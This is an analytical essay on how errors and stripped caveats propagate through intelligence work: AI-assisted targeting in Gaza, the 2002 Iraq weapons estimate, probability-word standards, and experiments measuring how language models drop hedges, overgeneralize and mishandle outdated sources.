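In February 2025, the Associated Press reported errors in the translations and documents attached to people's files. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". In one case, a machine translation into Hebrew got the word wrong, and the person checking it initially missed the error. People who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. An intelligence officer who happened to be present noticed the error.

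The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 high school students. The officer caught this mistake as well. It is unclear from the report whether only the people with the spreadsheet in their profiles were at risk, or all the students listed in it.

Both stories come from one anonymous officer and describe near misses. The Associated Press did not identify anyone the military attacked because of these errors. The stories are still evidence that the routine checks were weak, since a designated checker had already looked at the translation and the officer was there only by chance. The officer also reported seeing targeting mistakes based on bad translations, but the article does not describe them.

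The military replies that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target, and that AI produces targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". However, an officer in a hurry can easily skip checking the conversation itself. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) point out in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that a profile lists the time of a call and the people on it, but hearing the audio or reading a translated transcript takes an extra step.

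Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that the translation findings showed large language models were being used in targeting. Her claim goes a little further than the original investigation. Microsoft's data showed that the military heavily used translation tools and OpenAI models, but it didn't show which program had mistranslated the word for a grip.

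### What the 90% accuracy figure measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the military then approved sweeping use of the system. The 90% figure is an estimate of precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. It does not show what share of Gaza's residents Lavender classified correctly or what share of the militants it found.

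The article is less clear about what the checkers counted as correct. It describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but it also says that the remaining 10% of targets did not belong to the military wing. If checkers accepted a civil defense worker as affiliated, fewer than 90% of the targets were fighters. If they consulted the same telephone records as the software, they could also have confirmed its mistakes, just as the copied databases in Belgrade confirmed each other. Chance matters less because, with a sample of 300, it would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way.

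The figure could also go out of date. It described one period and one threshold, but officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and residents kept moving and exchanging phones. The military had reportedly stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed the intended person, so it had few results with which to correct the figure. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, listed the lack of such checks among the main concerns about the systems.

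The 90% figure also did not cover location. If the system identified the right person 90% of the time and that person was still at home a hypothetical 80% of the time, only 72% of strikes (0.9 × 0.8) would hit a correctly identified target.

B. spent the reported "20 seconds" confirming that each target was a man. The whole approval process took longer, because an assessment of civilian harm came afterward. The military denies that this check was the only one on identity and says an analyst must verify every target. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single airstrike.

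Many review times were possible between those extremes. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each, or 62 hours for each of a hundred analysts. In ten minutes, an analyst could open the file, read the evidence and perhaps listen to a call.

### How a small error rate produces thousands of wrong labels

A program can be right about nearly all civilians and still produce a list full of them, because there are so many more civilians than militants. Take 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are members of an armed group. A classifier finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It produces

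0.90 × 30,000 = 27,000 correct labels and

0.01 × 970,000 = 9,700 wrong ones.

Of the 36,700 people on the list, 9,700 (26%) are not members. A salesperson could truthfully describe this classifier as 99% accurate on civilians or 98.7% accurate overall. To reach 90% precision while still finding 27,000 members, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 3,000 people, or about 0.3% of non-members.

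Israel's reported estimate of Hamas's membership was also about 30,000, but the error rates here are invented. The total is only coincidentally close to the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked.

Suppose officers lower the threshold, so that the classifier finds 95% of members but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The list grows to 28,500 correct labels and 29,100 wrong ones, so more than half of it is wrong. Of the 20,900 people added, only 1,500 are members. Commanders reportedly shouted at B.'s colleagues to bring more targets. That pressure matters because the names added by lowering the threshold are those with the weakest evidence against them.

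Checking for men's voices would help somewhat, but it would leave every wrongly flagged man on the list. If half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the original threshold were women, the check would remove those 4,850 people and cut the share of wrong labels from 26% to about 15%.

A 10% error rate on the real total of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The military did not necessarily bomb all of them, and no published figure shows how many it did. The officers' timelines also differ. One said mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two, but others said the military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and expanded the tracking weeks later.

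### Language models built on intercepted speech

Unit 8200 has also been building its own large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, confirmed the project through three unnamed security sources. An officer who said he led the project had described it in a public lecture. One source said the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the military had begun to use it.

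The unit wanted its own model because existing ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. A model trained on everyday speech might make fewer mistakes like the one about the rocket grip, but it could also introduce new ones. Officers would be able to ask it about particular people, for example whether two of them had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project during their reserve duty, acknowledged that such models often give answers that make no sense.

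Even without fabricated information, a model's output could mislead an officer if the records are stale. For example, a database might still link a phone to a man who gave it away last year. If the records show a recent call from that phone to a militant, the model's output would be that the man spoke to the militant. An officer who reads only this output cannot see that it depends on an old link between the man and the phone.

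The military already uses smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search for words that suggest "troublemaking". Commanders in the West Bank can now read translated intelligence without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centers for help. This saves time, but it can bypass the language center staff, who are most likely to notice that a word has two meanings. The military declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee its technology to ensure the greatest possible accuracy.

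In 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud storage and AI services after an inquiry into mass surveillance, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported, citing the Guardian. Losing that access may have limited effect on the unit's own model because, according to Goshen, a security agency needs to run such software on an internal system.

### Wrong data or permissive rules

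Faulty data cannot explain all the civilian deaths. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that the limit for a senior commander sometimes exceeded 100. A strike within those limits could kill many civilians even if every record was correct. The military denies applying such fixed limits and says it does not attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

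Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak take the criticism further, concluding from their analysis of Lavender that the system violates humanitarian law. They discuss the analysis in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could make targeting more precise but finds that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

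The newest reporting suggests political leaders wanted that speed. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to Anadolu Agency's summary of the investigation, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the military's chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that his forces had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When the chief of staff answered that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bomb whatever he could.

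Anadolu adds that the military then brought in the AI systems. This must mean that it expanded their use, because the Gospel had been in service since 2021. If the account of the meeting is right, it helps explain why officers lowered thresholds and shortened checks, but it does not show that they knew particular labels were wrong. B., for one, trusted the statistics more than the judgment of a grieving soldier.

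Investigators with access to the strike files could separate the two causes. Finding that a militant listed in a file had given away his phone would be evidence of bad data. If the file was correct and a strike was approved on a junior militant at home with 15 civilians, that would suggest the rules were the cause.

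## The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons: how caveats were lost in summary

Officers in Gaza often approved a label without seeing the evidence behind it. Senior American officials who read about Iraq's weapons in 2002 were in a similar position, although people had written every summary without AI. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found neither substantial stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program.

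Two official inquiries compared the agencies' wording with the reports behind it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the Silberman-Robb Commission, appointed by President Bush, published its *Case Study* in 2005. The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments, according to the Arms Control Association.

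An intelligence estimate has a long main text and a short section of key judgments, and many readers look only at the key judgments. In this case the head of the CIA also published an unclassified white paper. Caveats in the main text disappeared from the key judgments, and more disappeared from the white paper. The Senate committee found that most of the major key judgments in the classified estimate already overstated the evidence or were not supported by it.

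### One source for the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks and rail cars came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let American officers do so. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into another European language, and DIA officers translated that back into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 of the resulting reports. Curveball described seven mobile production units, one of which had supposedly started work by 1997.

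The DIA's officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and did not try to find out whether the source was reliable. They left that to the analysts, who could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. There were warning signs. The one American official who met him before the war noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the path the trailers were supposed to use. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

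At first the agencies were careful. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" but said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002 CIA Director Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The main text of the October estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile facilities.

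There were other sources, but each had provided only one report. One of them, a defector associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had described mobile research laboratories rather than production units. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts began using it again in July. The phrase "multiple sources" was therefore true but misleading, because nearly all the detail came from the main source.

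The word "credible" caused a similar misunderstanding. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, analysts who called Curveball credible apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

The key judgments were even more categorical, stating that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." That sentence did not appear in the estimate's own section on biological weapons, and earlier papers had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that the sentence should have begun with "we assess".

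The missing caveats also affected people inside the CIA. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but considered it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim. He would have had more reason to press the point if the estimate had made clear how much depended on Curveball. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, never heard these doubts. In February 2003, he presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. That claim rested mainly on Curveball, as the National Security Archive explains.

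### The vote on the aluminum tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, but they disagreed about what the tubes were for. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. On 10 April it reported that the tubes had "little use" for anything else, although it noted that aluminum would be a step backward from the steel centrifuges Iraq had been about to mass-produce in 1991.

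The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, disagreed the next day. It said the tubes were barely wide enough for a practical centrifuge and that a conventional military use seemed more likely. By August its analysts had found that Iraq had long made 81-millimeter rockets from tubes of the same alloy, diameter and length.

From July 2001 to July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more papers about the tubes, with no new evidence on their purpose. Most went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. The papers relied partly on a supposed match between the tubes and a 1950s centrifuge design, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the tubes' walls were more than three times too thick. The military's rocket specialists had also told the CIA that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, but they had not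 looked up the requirements for the Iraqi rocket, the Italian one it copied or comparable American ones. Tenet testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002.

This time the key judgments did include the disagreement. They said that "most agencies" saw compelling evidence of a revived enrichment program, noted the Energy Department's view of the tubes in parentheses and put the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau in a box. But on the tubes, "most agencies" included two that mainly collect intelligence, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency. The four agencies that analyzed all kinds of intelligence were evenly split, with the CIA and the DIA in the majority and the Energy and State Departments dissenting.

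On the broader question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, the same four agencies voted three to one that it was. The majority was weaker than it looked, because its members had incompatible reasons:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
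| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | Probably not | No | Not shown |

The conclusion had majority support even though neither reason for it did. A summary that counts only the final votes omits this. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the rocket program best explained the tubes.

### What the public and the president read

The white paper began in May 2002 as a separate project. Its editors later borrowed the key judgments from the classified estimate and changed them on the way. The Senate committee set the two texts side by side:

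| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
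| Aluminum tubes | Names the Energy Department as disagreeing | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Small drones | Probably for biological attack, with an Air Force dissent | Probably for biological attack, according to "most analysts" |

The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he had asked for "we" to be removed only for reasons of style. He didn't know whose name the paper would carry, so readers might not know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that the sentences were judgments. His instruction may also explain why the paper left out the admission about the stockpile that began "Although we have little specific information". But a 1998 white paper on the same subject had expressed its doubts with almost no use of "we", through phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

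Officials had a different reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. They worried that Iraq would learn that its rocket explanation was believable and use it as a cover story. This reason isn't very convincing, because Iraq had declared the rockets to international inspectors years earlier. It also doesn't explain why the white paper left out the Air Force's view of the drones altogether.

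The editors made one sentence more alarming as well as more certain. The sentence listed ways Iraq could deliver biological weapons, and they added that Iraq might use these weapons against the American homeland. The classified text had discussed such an attack mainly as something Iraq might try if the regime feared for its survival.

The president received much shorter articles in the President's Daily Brief. The White House refused to show these to the Senate committee, but the Silberman-Robb Commission saw a selection. It found that the articles often failed to signal uncertainty and attributed claims to multiple sources when they rested very heavily on one. Some headlines were more alarming than the text. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another article, which other readers could mistake for additional evidence.

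Adding more caveats would not have been enough. The classified estimate already contained many, including an admission that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. That admission appeared on page 13 of about 90, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The commission accepted that too many qualifications make an analysis useless, but it argued that conclusions must be equivocal when the evidence is.

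### Layering

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, without much new reporting. It considered this legitimate as long as analysts carried forward the uncertainty in those judgments, which they often failed to do in the estimate.

The clearest example began with a tanker truck that analysts saw in satellite images of an ammunition depot. They thought it might be a decontamination vehicle, which could indicate chemical weapons. From this they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons between depots in the spring of 2002. From that they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and added much of its stockpile within the past year. But a State Department analyst told the committee that the truck could also serve as a water truck for fire safety.

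Some of the apparently new activity at the depots may have gone on earlier without being photographed. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly doubt accumulates. Suppose an argument has three steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the previous one is. The chance that all three are right is

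0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. If that happens in 10% of the cases where the argument fails, the conclusion's total probability rises to about 56%. An analyst who treats the first two steps as facts would report 80%.

Layering also carried errors from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably hiding the other. A reader who saw high confidence in both judgments could not tell that one partly depended on the other.

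### Circular reporting

As with the copied databases in Belgrade, separate confirmations of a claim about Iraq could all rest on one source. The CIA's reports from human sources usually did not show whether a series came from one person or several. Intelligence services in different countries also shared their conclusions without naming their sources. The commission thought this was one reason Western services seemed to agree about Iraq, because an agency could receive its own source's claim back from an ally and count it as confirmation.

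Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the analyst's estimate to about 56%, and four independent reports should raise it to about 97%. If all four reports came from one person repeating himself, the estimate should stay at about 56%.

Curveball helped to confirm his own story. When coalition troops found two suspicious trailers in Iraq in the spring of 2003, he looked at photographs and recognized parts like those he had described. That May, the CIA said the trailers were probably built to make biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had almost certainly built them to produce hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

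### The British dossier

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, acknowledged in a draft of 9 September 2002 that it had "little intelligence" on how Iraq planned to use chemical and biological weapons, and that it knew little about Iraq's work on them since late 1998. The government's public dossier later that month left out these caveats. As Salon (2004) pointed out, it stated instead that the intelligence "builds our understanding of Iraq's capabilities".

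Disarmament Diplomacy reported that an inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, called the omission of the committee's warnings a "serious weakness". Butler also criticized the dossier's claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes. According to the Acronym Institute, the original intelligence concerned only battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not explain this. The omission obscured which weapons the claim covered, rather than how certain it was, and a reader could easily imagine long-range missiles.

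The dossier named the Joint Intelligence Committee as its author, and The Independent reported Butler's conclusion that this led readers to put "more weight" on the intelligence than it could bear. The committee's reputation made it harder for them to notice that caveats were missing. In Washington, the caveats had been lost partly because it was uncertain who the author would be.

The later Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that the government should have seen the risk of combining the committee's assessments with a case for action. The committee worded its assessments to keep readers from putting too much weight on the evidence, whereas ministers were trying to persuade. Moving a sentence from an assessment into a case for action may change how readers understand it, even if the wording stays the same.

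### Probability words and confidence

A 2004 reform law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to put someone in charge of the quality of analysis. ODNI set common standards in 2007 and later revised them. They now form Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, analysts must explain what makes a judgment uncertain, including how current the information is. To express likelihood, they must use one of two fixed sets of terms. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists them with their ranges:

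| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The scale makes single judgments clearer, but some of its bands are wide enough to matter when judgments are layered. If three steps in an argument are each "likely", the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 17% (0.55³) to 51% (0.8³). In the directive's terms, that range runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even".

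The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and forbids analysts to express both in one sentence. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst with one untested source might also estimate an even chance, but with low confidence, because one more report could change the estimate considerably.

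Before the war, the agencies had sometimes rated the quality of their evidence separately from the likelihood of a claim. In December 2001 they put the chance that Iraq's weapons program included smallpox at 40–60% and rated their information as "poor". The 2002 estimate repeated that the chances were even, and the Senate committee found that the intelligence did not support the claim. A reader who knows only that the chances are even cannot tell whether the analysts have balanced evidence or hardly any.

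Confidence remains the less settled of the two. A National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 described the directive's guidance as hard to apply because it did not define confidence levels, and raised the question of whether the agencies should use them at all.

### Whether readers understand the words

Intelligence officers have known for decades that people read probability words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced American estimates from 1952 to 1967, described an early example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

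A fixed scale helps only if readers have it in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the directive's terms in an online experiment with 924 people. Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets right after the word, the figure rose to 66%. Letting people click on the full table, or see the range by pointing at the word, made no substantial difference. The participants were not policymakers, who may know the scale better, but the result suggests that a table at the front of a report does little for someone reading a sentence on page 13.

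Analysts may not follow the scale closely either. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argued that they rarely consult it and find it cumbersome, especially when they answer a question by telephone or email. The writer called it "quite unlikely" that analysts would use the scale and defined this as less than 30%. The phrase is not one of the scale's terms, and the number covers two of the directive's bands and part of a third, which is the kind of confusion the scale should prevent.

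Later technical amendments to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) cover yearly training for analysts and the officials who handle concerns about analysis. They do not address drafting by AI, although language models can also drop caveats when they summarize.

### Describing the source

Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in reference notes and describe what affects each source's quality, such as access, motives and the age of the information. It also provides for a short statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the main judgments.

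For the mobile laboratories, such a statement might have read: "This judgment rests mainly on one defector, whom no American officer has questioned about his claims." It would have corrected the impression given by the phrase "multiple sources", and the CIA's division chief might have seen from it why his doubts mattered. It would have helped less with the tubes, because the agencies had the facts about the purchase but disagreed about how to interpret them.

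A source description is useful only while it is accurate. The DIA issued a warning about the defector from the Iraqi National Congress, but his report continued to circulate without it. After the war, the head of the CIA began work on standards for electronically linking such warnings to the original reports, a simple form of machine-readable sourcing.

Both directives govern what analysts write, not what politicians do with it. The DIA's representative helped check Powell's speech to the United Nations without realizing that one of its claims came from the defector his agency had called a fabricator.

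## Language models given old, conflicting or hedged sources: what experiments found

People stripped the caveats from the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons. Language models also drop caveats when they summarize, and researchers have measured how often. Researchers have also given models outdated and contradictory documents, and passed one model's output to the next to see what information is kept. Most of these experiments use public material such as medical notes, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles.

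### Hedged sources

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "probably", that shows how sure someone is. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges became more frequent, but not enough to offset the loss. If summarizing an intercepted telephone call has the same effect, an analyst who reads only the summary will miss that the speaker sounded unsure.

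In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them in the style of The New York Times. The same models paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each output or its source expressed more certainty, without labels showing which was which.

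The models changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases. Two of them changed it in about 75% of the news versions. Rates for radiology were lower, between 12.5% and 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the image showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

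Larger models were only somewhat better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but their rates on radiology paraphrases were similar, at 27% and 29%. GPT-5.4 changed 46% of its news versions, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. About two-thirds of those changes made the claim weaker, so the tendency to make claims sound more certain is common but not universal.

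Explicitly instructing the models to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported cut the average share of news versions that misstated the source's certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the models would look unbiased on average despite those errors.

These rates do not apply directly to whole reports. When the models worked on whole documents, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. Nobody has thoroughly checked the document-level scoring against human judgments. Even for single sentences, the 129 people who helped validate the method often disagreed about which of two versions sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

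In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models, GPT-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarize 1,200 clinical documents for another clinician or rewrite them for the patient. A program had marked 9,184 conditions in the documents, along with the words that showed how sure the doctor was. When a condition appeared in the output, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases they removed the hedge, for example by turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". They added doubt in 1% to 2%.

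The models also left out many conditions. With both kinds of loss combined, only about 24% of the conditions in the source reached an ordinary clinician summary with the right level of certainty. An instruction to preserve uncertain statements raised this to 42% for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.678 × 0.625). Some omission is normal in a summary, but the reader cannot tell whether the doctor had no doubts or the model left them out.

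When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. So it could often recognize hedges that it failed to keep, which suggests that the pressure to write short, fluent text is part of the problem. However, about a third of the marked phrases in the test were firm denials, such as "no pneumonia", so the rates do not measure doubt alone. Reviewers also found that the program had marked only 82% of a sample correctly.

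In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing faults such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

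The assistants had to find their own sources, so the study is closer to real use than a test with a supplied text. It is also harder to interpret, because the 20% figure combines outdated information with invented details and does not show how often old sources caused the errors. The full BBC/EBU report noted improvements since an earlier BBC study but cautioned against comparing the two sets of results directly. The assistants have changed again since 2025.

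*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models overstate findings by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. A summary's conclusion counted as broader than the original if it dropped a quantity or a specific group, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one paper reported that a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a particular group of young patients. In Llama 3.3's summary, the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

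Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and instruction. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from their sources in how broad their conclusions were. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Those experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with press officers or hurried staff. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

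The change of tense matters most for stale records. A model that rewrites "the army stored ammunition here" as "the army stores ammunition here" turns a claim that may remain true forever into one that can become false the next day. It also removes a clue to the record's age, even if it keeps every hedge.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. In the two 2026 studies, instructions that specifically mentioned uncertainty helped. It may therefore be safer to tell a model exactly what to preserve than to ask for accuracy in general, although the studies also used different models.

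The studies also conflict on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. The lowest setting reduced overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but increased changes in certainty in Belem and colleagues' test. Both results can be right, because a summary can keep the word "may" while extending a finding from one group of patients to everyone. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overgeneralize partly because they treat sweeping scientific statements as more credible than they should.

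### Old sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model fetches documents and answers from them. The search program often represents the question and each passage as a list of numbers and picks the passages most similar to the question. Similarity reveals little about a passage's age. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. The old and new versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit.

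The program can also rank an old passage above a newer one because its wording is closer to the question. If a planner asks about an "ammunition store" at a depot, a 2016 report that uses those words may rank above a 2019 report about a new clinic. The problem is worse when many documents repeat the old label. Suppose eight documents repeat it, one contains the correction, and all nine are equally similar to the question. If the program picks five at random, the correction has a 56% chance (5/9) of being included, and even then the old label outnumbers it four to one.

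A passage may not show its age. Search programs usually split documents into short pieces, which can separate a passage from the date in the document's heading. Even if the date is kept, it may not be the as-of date of the individual fact, which is the one that matters. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document published in 2023 can describe events of 2020.

The newest test shows that current models still struggle when they have the right documents. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models web search and asked them questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without it. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49.3%. The published percentages imply only 144 questions, so differences of a few points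 mean little.

To find out why the models failed, Hu and colleagues reran them with only the documents that contained the answer. If a model now succeeded, they restored the rest of the search results. If it then failed again, the other pages had evidently distracted it. Such distraction was the main cause of failure in the two best models. The researchers also found errors in the answer keys, and 76% of these errors arose because the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

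They also criticized earlier tests as too easy, because nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one and a model could succeed just by choosing the newest. Their own harder test adds recent pages that answer a slightly different question, and old claims that an unreliable site has republished under a new date. The republished claims resemble an American target record that an analyst revises in 2023 using a 2016 photograph. They found that tests made up mostly of outdated documents substantially underestimate the difficulty of the task.

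*When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested a system that reordered passages by when they were added, and warns that such sorting can also push relevant passages down the list. The test used small models and specific designs, so it does not show that every date-aware search fails this way.

Whether dates help depends on how the system uses them. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), adding dates to the question lowered the retrieval score of an ordinary keyword search from 0.21 to 0.15, perhaps because the search then matched documents that merely mentioned those dates. Keeping only documents from the correct period raised the score to 0.33. However, the filter took the correct period from the answer key, which an analyst who doesn't know when a building changed use would not have.

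Tracking versions of the same document is more promising. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. This works best when the system knows that one document replaces another, but nothing linked the 2019 note on the Minab school to any document that replaced it.

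*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of the effect of a single outdated passage. It tested three models on 10,000 questions, drawn from a set of 96,124 about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. With one current passage and six irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 88 out of 100. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its score fell to 64 and its share of wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 15.9%. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 70 to 33.

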